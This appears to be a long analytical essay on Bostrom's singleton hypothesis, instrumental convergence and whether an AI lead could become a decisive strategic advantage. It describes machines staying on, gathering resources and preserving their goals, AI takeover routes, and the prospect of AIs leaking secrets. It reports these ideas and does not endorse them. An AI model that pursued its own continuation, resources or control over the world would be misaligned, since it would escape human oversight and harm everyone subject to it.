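Bostrom assumed in 1998 that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. It would have a reason to keep them, since a machine with other values would not pursue its present ones, but it might not know how to keep them. If it failed, even a correct account of the first machine's goals would be a poor basis for predicting what the tenth would do.

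### Similar aims from different goals

People may be able to predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal. In Arbital's example, people find a giant alien machine containing hard metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell what the machine is for, but they can see that it distributes energy efficiently. Energy is useful for almost anything, so they can infer that an intelligent designer built the machine for some purpose. Instrumental convergence is the general idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to share intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and preserving their goals.

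In 1998, Bostrom predicted that the superintelligence resulting from the Singularity would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He could predict the expansion into space without knowing whether the superintelligence's goal would be benches or happiness, because more matter would help with either.

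We can prove little by counting a machine's possible goals until we know which goals training tends to produce. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it should stay on. But developers do not pick goals at random. If training made the "off" outcome a hundred times as likely to be the favourite as any one of the others, there would be about a 92% chance that the machine should switch itself off.

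The forecast also assumes that the machine has goals for the future of the world and can always use more resources to pursue them. A machine whose only goal is to answer the present question honestly has little use for a galaxy's resources. But a limited goal is not a complete safeguard, because a machine designed to keep one room at 20°C forever might gather resources to protect the room against every conceivable accident.

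Even machines that want resources might not want ours. Nielsen observed that people and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, and that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that humans hardly use. He added that Richard Feynman, though brilliant, never ran for president. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though lesser superhuman minds might have to stay on Earth with us. The comparison is also worrying, because people kill bacteria whenever they get in the way.

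In 1998 Yudkowsky predicted a different kind of convergence, in which superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If that were right, their final goals would be among the easiest things to predict about them. He declared that he would side with them against humanity if he had to choose. Bostrom's comment rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will abandon its goal for a worthier one. He wrote that this tendency is at most a fact about human psychology. Yudkowsky later accepted this view.

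### How much of the wall is left

Some things can be known about the world after the Singularity, because physical limits will still apply. Whether superhuman minds might have thoughts that no person could ever understand is still an open question. Hanson's argument from language is a reason to doubt that they would, but nobody can test the argument without such a mind to study.

People cannot foresee the particular moves and inventions of much better minds in any field complex enough to leave room for superior skill. Weak chess players have always had this problem against strong ones, so it is hardly a break in history. It would be new, however, for the problem to arise in science, business, war and politics all at once.

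Vinge's mild claim that progress would become harder to understand than ever is plausible even if alignment succeeds. Bostrom noted that we could be certain a superintelligence would maximise pleasure and still have no idea what arrangement of matter would do that, or what it would be like to live in it.

How much this loss of foresight matters depends on the speed of takeoff. Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that people who became more intelligent would also see further ahead, so the limit of what they could predict would keep moving back. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way. In a slow takeoff, even unenhanced forecasters could keep correcting their models, as METR did when Anthropic's progress sped up, but a takeoff lasting a few hours would leave them no time to do so. According to Finney and colleagues, when Vinge ranked his scenarios that September,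 he put a very hard takeoff first, which may be why he thought the limit on prediction was so firm.

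## What counts as a singleton

Bostrom argued in 1998 that economics could help predict the world after the Singularity only if rivals still competed in it. A singleton is his name for a world where, at the highest level, they do not. In his 2005 note, Bostrom gives the single agency at the top of such a world two powers:

- **Security:** it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside.
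- **Control:** it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton must have both powers, but it doesn't have to use them all the time. A world government that could set every tax rate but let local councils do so would still have control.

A singleton's powers have to reach every possible rival. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to ever affect each other.

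### World republics, machines and moral codes

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world republic, a dictatorship, an all-powerful machine, and a "transcending upload" that takes over the world. A transcending upload is a human mind that has moved from a brain to a computer and then become superintelligent.

Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts these values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense.

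*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already described how this might happen. To explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, Bostrom supposed that there might be a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately. If every advanced civilisation built superhuman AI, each AI might discover this reason, then either seize power or persuade its government to act on it. He called the general idea the strong convergence hypothesis.

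But shared values don't always produce unity. Kant retells an old joke in which King Francis I of France says that he and his rival, the emperor Charles V, want the same thing, because both want Milan. To act as one agency, people would have to want the same state of the world, not the same prize for themselves. They would also need a way to settle disagreements about facts. Bostrom's view that a very intelligent being need not give up its goal for a worthier one is a further reason to doubt that values would converge.

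The other example without a ruler is a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining. Suppose that following the code costs a firm 2% of its income, while followers give each other terms worth 5% on the business they do together. A firm then gains by joining if more than 40% of its business is with followers. The code spreads to everyone above that level and loses followers below it.

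Even a universal code might not be a singleton. Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, and a universal rule against theft would not do that. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry, a contributor called Pablo writes that humanity has to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". On this reading, a singleton does not require anyone to be in charge.

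A singleton could contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect the representatives who decide its policy. When Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that Bostrom's idea implied a world without competition, Bostrom replied that a singleton could choose to have "a tooth-and-claw ecology" inside it. At the other extreme, a machine alone on a dead planet would also meet the definition. *Singleton*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, points out that a singleton might wipe out civilisation on coming to power.

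A singleton does not have to be visible. A superintelligent machine might only maintain certain background conditions, such as basic security, so that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to micromanage.

In November 1998 a correspondent, Peter McCluskey, suggested calling what Bostrom had described a "noncoercive world government", and remarked that the words sounded odd together. Bostrom answered with the example of people who live as uploads. A singleton could arrange their world so that nobody was physically able to injure or rob anyone else. The ban on theft would then work like a law of nature and need no police.

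### How the definition changed

Bostrom used the word "singleton" in this sense at least four years before it appeared in his published work. In a mailing-list post of September 1998, he defined it as a power that "does not face any external competition" and is constrained only by physical nature and the standards it sets itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future".

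In November 1998 Bostrom was still looking for "a really good" definition of a singleton, and said that the concept had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. As an example of what a singleton rules out, he gave Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources that all of them could have used. He added that the singleton hypothesis leaves open what the world would be efficient *for*.

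The concept first appeared in print in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), near the end of an appendix about evolution. Bostrom feared that competition might eventually eliminate everything people value, and argued that societies could prevent this only by coordinating. That might require "only one independent agent" at the highest level. He called it an open question whether a singleton would ever form. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he developed the argument at length from a draft he had circulated in May 2001. He added a stable alliance of leading powers to the list of possible singletons, and said that a singleton must also prevent challenges from within.

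A world empire on the brink of civil war would be a singleton under the 1998 definition, because it has no outside competitor, but not under the 2005 definition, because it can't prevent an internal threat to its existence.

By 2005 the thesis had become the singleton hypothesis. Bostrom had dropped "permanent" and "non-distant" and said only "eventually", which made the claim much easier to defend.

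In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom emphasized what a singleton can do, calling it "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". A coordination problem here is one where everyone would be better off acting together but each party has reasons to act alone, as in an arms race. His list of possible singletons now included an alien overlord. The book introduces the term while discussing whether the leading AI project could gain control of the world, which helps explain why many readers associate singletons with machines. In the earlier papers, AI was only one of several possibilities.

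### Three test cases

**The United Nations** is the closest thing to a world government that has existed, but it has neither of the powers Bostrom lists for a singleton. Its Security Council can order sanctions or military action, and the UN Charter obliges members to comply. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such an order, so the Council can't act against any of them. The UN also has no army of its own. It can't levy taxes, so it bills its members, and a country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The UN has occasionally governed territory, including East Timor from 1999 to 2002, but only with the agreement of its strongest members.

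If the five countries with a veto on the UN Security Council always agreed, they might come close to the stable alliance on Bostrom's list. A singleton would then be working through the UN. Their frequent vetoes show how far they are from such agreement.

**The United States from 1945 to 1949** is a harder case. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of these weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

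Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the American nuclear monopoly as a chance to create a singleton. The United States could have threatened the Soviet Union, and if necessary attacked it, before it had a bomb. Or it could have used its advantage to bring about a world government with itself at the centre, which, according to the article, had a fair chance of success.

In practice, the monopoly gave the United States neither power over its main rival. The Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built a bomb. The powers are abilities, so the failure to stop the Soviet programme does not by itself prove that the United States lacked the power of security. But stopping the programme by force would have meant a major war. The United States had few bombs in the first years, and the Soviet army was well placed to advance into western Europe. A country that still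 has to win such a war to control its rivals is only a contender for the top position.

**A verified global treaty on one technology** could commit every state never to build a certain weapon, with inspectors who reliably detect any breach. The treaty would solve one coordination problem, but it wouldn't control taxes, territory or anything else outside its subject. It also might not survive a breach, because inspectors could detect one without being able to stop it. Many arms control treaties also allow members to withdraw, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

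A treaty needs stricter enforcement when a single violation can do more damage. In 2002 Bostrom contrasted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. Imperfect regulation may be enough for the chemicals, because a few violations do little damage, but a single violation involving the robots could kill everyone. He doubted that a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance could prevent every violation. Bribing every reluctant state to join might also fail, because each could hold out for a higher price.

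A treaty that could not tolerate one breach would therefore need an agency able to overpower even its strongest member. Such an agency could probably make members do other things too. It might be a singleton even if it never enforced any other rule, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom allows for one that strictly confines itself to upholding certain treaty rules. So the scope of the rules doesn't settle whether a treaty has created a singleton. A body that regulates only one technology may be a singleton if it could do much more, but not if that is all it can do.

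Governments have already disagreed over this kind of enforcement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority and let no country veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union expected other countries to outvote it, and it refused because a treaty strong enough to work looked too much like government by its rivals.

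### The case for the singleton hypothesis

Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but he doesn't give a probability. One of his reasons is the long historical trend towards larger political units. In 2004 he called a singleton the "logical culmination" of this trend, and warned against judging the chances of one by "ephemeral trends in current international affairs".

Bostrom's trend is real, but it gives little information about the last step, from two blocs to one. That step could be harder than all the earlier steps from thousands of units to two, because communities have often united out of fear of an outside enemy, and a world about to unite has no outside enemy left on Earth. A world of two superpowers would be near the end of the trend but would not be a singleton.

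Bostrom also points to technologies that could make a singleton easier to create. Better communications would help a large organisation to coordinate. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could support a dictatorship, by letting a government find its opponents, or a voluntary union, by letting rival states check that each was keeping its promises. He lists mind control and AI as well. An agency with a decisive lead in some technology might also gain sole control without anyone else's consent.

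The third reason is demand for an agency that can solve arms races and similar problems. A catastrophe could suddenly increase that demand. The League of Nations and the United Nations, both products of world wars, show how quickly governments can create institutions after a disaster. But even after wars that killed tens of millions of people, the strongest states gave up little power. They kept their armies and their freedom to refuse the institutions' decisions.

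Bostrom also accepts that "enlightened resistance" might reduce the chance of a singleton forming if its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that practically no one in the academic debates it surveys wants a centralised, coercive world government. The entry describes what theorists want rather than forecasting what will happen, but a voluntary world state would need supporters.

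The hypothesis is much more likely to be true because it says only that a singleton will form "eventually". Even if the chance in any one century is small, a singleton becomes nearly certain if civilisation lasts long enough and the chance never disappears. For example, if the chance is 1% in every century, the chance that a singleton forms within 10,000 years is about 63%, and within 50,000 years it is over 99%.

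Humanity might die out or scatter so widely that nothing could ever unite it, and then a singleton could never form. If the chance of either happening is 2% per century, and the chance of a singleton forming is 1%, the singleton comes first only about a third of the time. With constant chances, a singleton is "more likely than not" to form only if its chance per century is higher than the combined chance of extinction and permanent scattering. A trend in the size of states isn't enough to show this.

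### Reasons for doubt

The number of states has grown since 1945, and UN membership has risen from 51 to 193. The UN figures overstate the change, since Germany, Japan and several other countries already existed but were not founding members. But most of the increase came from the break-up of empires. Those empires were among the largest political units in history, so the trend towards larger units partly reversed. Bostrom could reply that eighty years is a short time, and that the new states joined international organisations as soon as they became independent. The reply is fair, but membership shows that states cooperate more, and governments that each keep the power to refuse a decision could cooperate indefinitely without forming a singleton.

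Bostrom also notes that as more of life and the economy moves online, encryption could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, though it would be less of an obstacle to one based on shared values. Encryption could even help a singleton last. Bostrom suggests encrypting the control systems of self-replicating machines so that any random change would almost certainly make them useless, which would prevent the machines' descendants from gradually evolving into rivals.

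Distance is a more serious difficulty. A government on Earth would need more than eight years to send a question to the nearest star and get an answer, so it could not manage events there. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would be to give any offspring the same desire. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. A singleton could also wait to colonise space until it had the means to instil this obedience.

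The chance of a defection also has to approach zero fast enough. Suppose it is 1 in 100 in the first generation of colonists, 1 in 101 in the next, then 1 in 102 and so on. Somebody is then certain to defect eventually, even though the chance approaches zero. If the chances are instead 1 in 100², 1 in 101², 1 in 102² and so on, there is a 99% chance that nobody ever does. The safeguards therefore have to improve quickly while the number of colonies that could defect is growing. Waiting would help only if nobody else could leave in the meantime, so the singleton would have to form before independent groups settled in space.

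Bostrom's definition covers several forms of singleton, and each form he adds makes the singleton hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative if true. Someone who learned that a singleton would exist in the year 3000 would not know whether to expect a world republic, a tyrant, a ruling machine or a shared moral code. The arguments for the hypothesis also support different forms. The growth of states is evidence for a world government but hardly for converged values, and a fast takeoff would make a ruling machine more likely but not a world republic.

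The hypothesis is also hard to test. It has no deadline, so no number of centuries without a singleton could refute it. And if a singleton could be almost invisible, people might not know when the hypothesis had come true. Today's arms races are good evidence against a singleton that wants to prevent them, but weaker evidence against one that doesn't care.

Bostrom defends the broad definition by arguing that all singletons share one important property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. An intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently from one without it. This gives the hypothesis some content, since it rules out a future in which independent powers compete forever. But the hypothesis concerns only this ability and leaves out most of what people would want to know about a future with a singleton.

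### Wendt's world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made a narrower prediction with much more confidence. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argued that the world will end up with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, a criterion adapted from a common definition of a state. He regards this as the stable end point of the international system's development.

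In Wendt's account, two forces drive the process. Individuals and groups struggle to be recognised as subjects in their own right, and keep struggling until they are. Meanwhile, states without a common government develop ever more destructive weapons, so settling these struggles by war does more harm. Wendt expects the system to pass through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state, which can come about without anyone intending it.

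Wendt's world state differs from a singleton mainly in that it must be legitimate. A machine that ruled people against their will could be a singleton, but not a world state in his sense. He allows that one power might create a world state by conquering everyone else, provided it then recognised its victims as full subjects. He does not require a centrally controlled army or a central decision-making body, but a world state without them could still be a singleton under Bostrom's broad idea of an agency if its members acted together reliably enough.

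Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accepted that a world state was possible but argued that a constructivist should not call it inevitable. Constructivism, Wendt's school of thought, holds that people make and remake international politics through their ideas and choices. Shannon objected that very little apart from death is beyond the power of human free will.

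Even if people's choices do tend in the direction Wendt describes, they may still not lead to a world state. The destructive weapons that are supposed to push states together could end civilisation before the states unite. A government with good enough surveillance might also suppress the struggle for recognition without satisfying it. The world could then settle into a tyranny that Bostrom would call a singleton but Wendt would not call a world state.

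## How a technological lead could turn into sole control

A technological lead is the route to a singleton that has mattered most in thinking about AI. In his 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that an agency far enough ahead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its own security depends on. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on this kind of lead, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world, though the holder might never use it.

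Getting from a lead to sole control takes several steps:

1. One project reaches some level of AI before its rivals do, which gives it a lead in time.
2. Its AI becomes much more capable than theirs.
3. The more capable AI gives it enough military or economic power to defeat or outgrow all its rivals together.
4. Whoever controls the project, or the AI itself, decides to use that power.
5. The resulting control holds, so that nobody can later undo it.

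By Bostrom's definition, a project has a decisive strategic advantage once it completes step 3, but there is no singleton until step 5. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on what an American lead in AI might mean for other governments, calls an advantage decisive only if the holder could also keep that position indefinitely, which makes step 5 part of the definition.

### What a three-month lead is worth

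If two projects follow the same growth curve and one is three months ahead, its lead in time stays the same, but its lead in capability depends on the returns parameter r, the exponent in the growth equation. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's, assuming the leader starts at level 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Time since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
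|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 years | 1.16 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
| 1.9 years | 1.14 | 1.28 | 12 |
| 1.99 years | 1.14 | 1.28 | 676 |

The formula for the last column is (1 + 0.25/(2 − t))², where t is the time in years and 0.25 is the rival's delay. At 1.9 years the leader has reached 400 and the rival only 33. The rival has made no mistakes and is just where the leader was three months earlier.

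The largest gaps in capability would be brief. If capability can't rise above 400, the leader reaches that limit at 1.9 years and stops, and the rival reaches it three months later. The leader would be at least twice as capable as its rival for about eight and a half months, but at least ten times as capable for only 18 days.

A gap could last longer if growth settled into a fast exponential, which Ord expects once developers can't shorten the generation time any further. If capability then doubled every month, a three-month lead would keep the leader eight times as capable as its rival until growth levelled off. Ord thinks a widening gap like this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

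The calculation assumes that the projects have equal resources and learn nothing from each other. A leader with more chips would pull away faster than the table shows, while a rival that copied the leader's ideas would fall behind less. If capability means the efficiency of AI software, a twelvefold advantage means twelve times as many AI researchers of the same ability.

### Whether one project could pull away

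In his chapter, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the time separating the leader from the runner-up. In past technological races, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States put a satellite into orbit four months after the Soviet Union. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will finish it before a rival two months behind has started, so one project probably goes through it alone. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff lasting months.

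Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach a similar conclusion about slow takeoffs. They add that a company that developed human-level AI commercially would probably license copies to others, which would spread the power further. Sotala (2016) writes that people usually connect a decisive strategic advantage with a hard takeoff, but his title, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, indicates that the advantage might not need one.

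Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI, built by a small team, could improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined, perhaps within weeks. One of his reasons was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet the difference gave people control of the planet. Another was that an AI could work on its own design.

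Hanson looked instead at farming and industry, the last two changes that made the world economy grow much faster. Neither let one village or one factory take over the world, because innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which spread through trade and imitation. To outgrow everyone else, a single project would have to find improvements faster than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought the economy might one day double every few weeks, but he expected many parties to share in that growth.

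Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what intelligence is made of. If it depends on a few deep insights, one team could find them and keep them secret, but if it depends on an enormous stock of knowledge and tools, no team could produce it alone. They also disagreed about whether AIs of different designs could easily trade what they had learned. In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed earlier champions at Go without studying human games, as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that success at one well-defined game is little evidence of the ability to do most human jobs.

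Today's language models give some support to both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A fairly simple training method produces a wide range of skills, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But training also takes vast amounts of human writing and very large numbers of chips, and rival firms regularly match each other's models within months, which fits Hanson's view better.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, since output would grow by about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% now. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming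 the economy. The leader would then face rivals with AI nearly as good as its own. This is a good argument against one project surprising an otherwise ordinary world. But if growth is steep enough, a rival that is only a short time behind can still have much less capable AI.

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted Christiano's picture of a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that for much of the past two centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months should give the same advantage. Since leads of that size are fairly common in technology,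 Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could take over at more than 30%.

An obvious weakness of the historical comparison is that armies depend on the economy around them. If the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, its tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the world could not yet have supplied enough. An AI project sent back 30 years would have similar trouble replacing its chips.

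Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that nobody else knows, and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to catch up. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast and the project still has 100 secret ideas, its rivals need about five weeks. To keep a lead of one year, the project would need 1,000 secret ideas. Its lead in time therefore shrinks as research speeds up, unless the project does a large share of the research itself. Kokotajlo still thought a lead of months or a few years would be enough, but he became much less confident that anyone could keep one throughout a takeoff. He suggested that one company might manage it if it did about 30% of the strategically important research.

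This correction also shows that the table assumes each project relies only on its own progress, which is why the rival stays exactly three months behind. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which an AI system improves mainly through its own work rather than that of outsiders. Before the crossover, faster progress in the outside world helps rivals catch up, but afterward the leader can use most of its advantage to increase its lead.

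Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that a project that keeps its innovations to itself still needs chips, energy and other people's inventions. Rivals that sell their technology can buy more of all these, so they should grow faster. But a company can also earn money by selling the answers its AI produces without revealing how the AI works, much as search engines do, and a government can fund a secret project from taxes. Christiano thought that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

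Drexler questioned the assumption that the leader would be one superintelligent agent. In a 2019 report, he described a future in which people automate AI research through many specialised services, such as chip design and software testing. Together, these services could improve AI as fast as a self-improving agent would, though none of them would have goals for the world or control the others. This scenario is plausible, and today's AI industry resembles it in some ways. It is mainly relevant to whether an AI could take over, because one company or state could still own most of the services.

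### How large the leads are now

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

Some of those changes may be noise. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 (uncertainty range 155.4 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). The ranges overlap so much that the table doesn't settle which model is better. Still, leads that small are evidence that no developer is far ahead among public models.

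Rivals further back are months behind. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. The delay depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

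These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on LessWrong, used tests with private questions and found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that such tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run the open models may run them badly.

Epoch AI has also compared countries, and in its data every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the idea that a lead in AI will last, cites figures showing that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within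 a year. But models that answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is far more capable, so a shrinking gap on an easy test is weak evidence that the models have become equally capable. Measuring the delay in months, as Epoch does, avoids some of this problem.

The same growth model can turn these delays into gaps in capability:

| Delay | Exponential growth | r = 1.5, after 1 year | r = 1.5, after 1.9 years |
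|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time at the top) | 1.14 | 1.29 | 5.5 |
| 4 months (open models) | 1.40 | 1.78 | 19 |
| 7 months (Chinese models) | 1.79 | 2.51 | 47 |

The rates are illustrative, not measured. The table shows only that delays which seem unimportant today could matter a great deal if growth became steep, even if no rival slowed down.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, like those that METR saw at Anthropic. A company that appears level with its competitors could therefore be several months ahead. Its competitors may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't tell whether the true gaps are larger or smaller than the published ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. If so, two companies with equally good models could still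 differ greatly in what they can do with them.

### Theft and imitation

A rival that can steal the leader's technology does not have to rediscover it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any developer can currently protect its models from a determined state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-funded state attackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a few months of quick fixes could not bring companies to level four or five.

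A rival that steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets a finished copy, but it also needs enough chips to run the copy and enough skill to improve it. In the example with r = 1.5, a theft that cut the rival's delay from three months to one would reduce the leader's advantage at 1.9 years from twelvefold to about 3.4-fold. The rival would have to keep stealing to avoid falling further behind in capability.

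Imitation is easier than invention. A competitor can pay for access to a better model and train its own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Even an announcement can help competitors. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1. OpenAI introduced the model with a graph showing that its performance improved as it spent more computing power on each answer, so others knew what to try. China's DeepSeek-R1 soon built on training techniques that American companies had developed.

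Secrets might become easier to keep once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that human spies are useless in a data centre where no people work, and that a company could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people. They also expect an AI further into an intelligence explosion to be much better at defending itself against hackers. This is plausible if the company can trust its AIs, but if it can't, any AI that knows its secrets could leak them much faster than a human spy could.

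Stolen knowledge may also take time to use. Soviet spies inside the American atomic bomb project passed on important designs, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to catch up. It had to produce the plutonium itself. Software requires no such material, but running it requires chips.

### Nuclear weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

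That claim requires much more than better weapons. A nuclear-armed country deters attack by being able to retaliate after it has been hit. To prevent retaliation, the attacker has to find and destroy the other side's missiles and submarines, disable the systems that command them or shoot down whatever is launched, and it has to succeed almost completely. If the defender has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all is only about 37%. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance rises to about 90%, but a 10% risk of losing a city would still deter most governments.

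AI might nevertheless weaken nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention swarms of autonomous weapons that could attack command systems very quickly, and better intelligence about where submarines and mobile missiles are. They also warn that a country might fear for its weapons even if its rival could not find them. It would then have reason to keep its forces ready to launch at short notice and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. A technological lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it were too small to make a first strike safe.

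Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the common view that some particular level of AI would let its owner dominate everyone who has not reached it. They suggest that the distance between competitors might matter more. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, for example, AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching a particular level first would bring little advantage, and a rival that stayed close behind would remain safe.

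Based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that anyone could quickly turn AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having enough of the important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. A leader with a thousand times as many good designs as its rival might still have only slightly more factories.

Deterrence can stop a government from invading, but few governments would risk nuclear war because a neighbour's economy was growing too fast.

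### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's article examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The author describes the conclusions as speculative and lightly held.

When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of the world economy stay constant. Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this. If machines can do both mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in more labour, which produces more output, and growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Most economists, the article acknowledges, do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much. For an economy that starts with output Y, its example uses:

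output at time t = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Suppose r = 2 in the growth equation and one country starts with 60% of world output. By the time that country's output has risen tenfold, the rest of the world's has risen only 2.5-fold, and the leader has 86% of the total. Once the leader's output has risen a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another. The United States produces about 25%, so if the rest of the world formed a single trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. Forethought thinks the AI transition could put the United States above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring it to about 70%. Britain is an imperfect precedent, though,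 because its lead did not give it control of the world and other countries later caught up by copying it.

A country that tried to grow alone would also need every essential product, and no country makes them all. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the rest of the supply chain is spread across many countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would then keep its share and could still outgrow the others afterwards. If its economy then doubled at least once a year, the loss might seem acceptable, and threatening to end trade could help it negotiate favourable terms. It could also reduce trade gradually.

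This answer depends on the country surviving a period without its suppliers. Better software can't immediately replace a chip factory or a power station, and the countries that own them could use the delay to cooperate against the leader. They have considerable influence over the leader until it can make its own chips. This is less of a problem for an alliance, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and have most of the chip supply chain.

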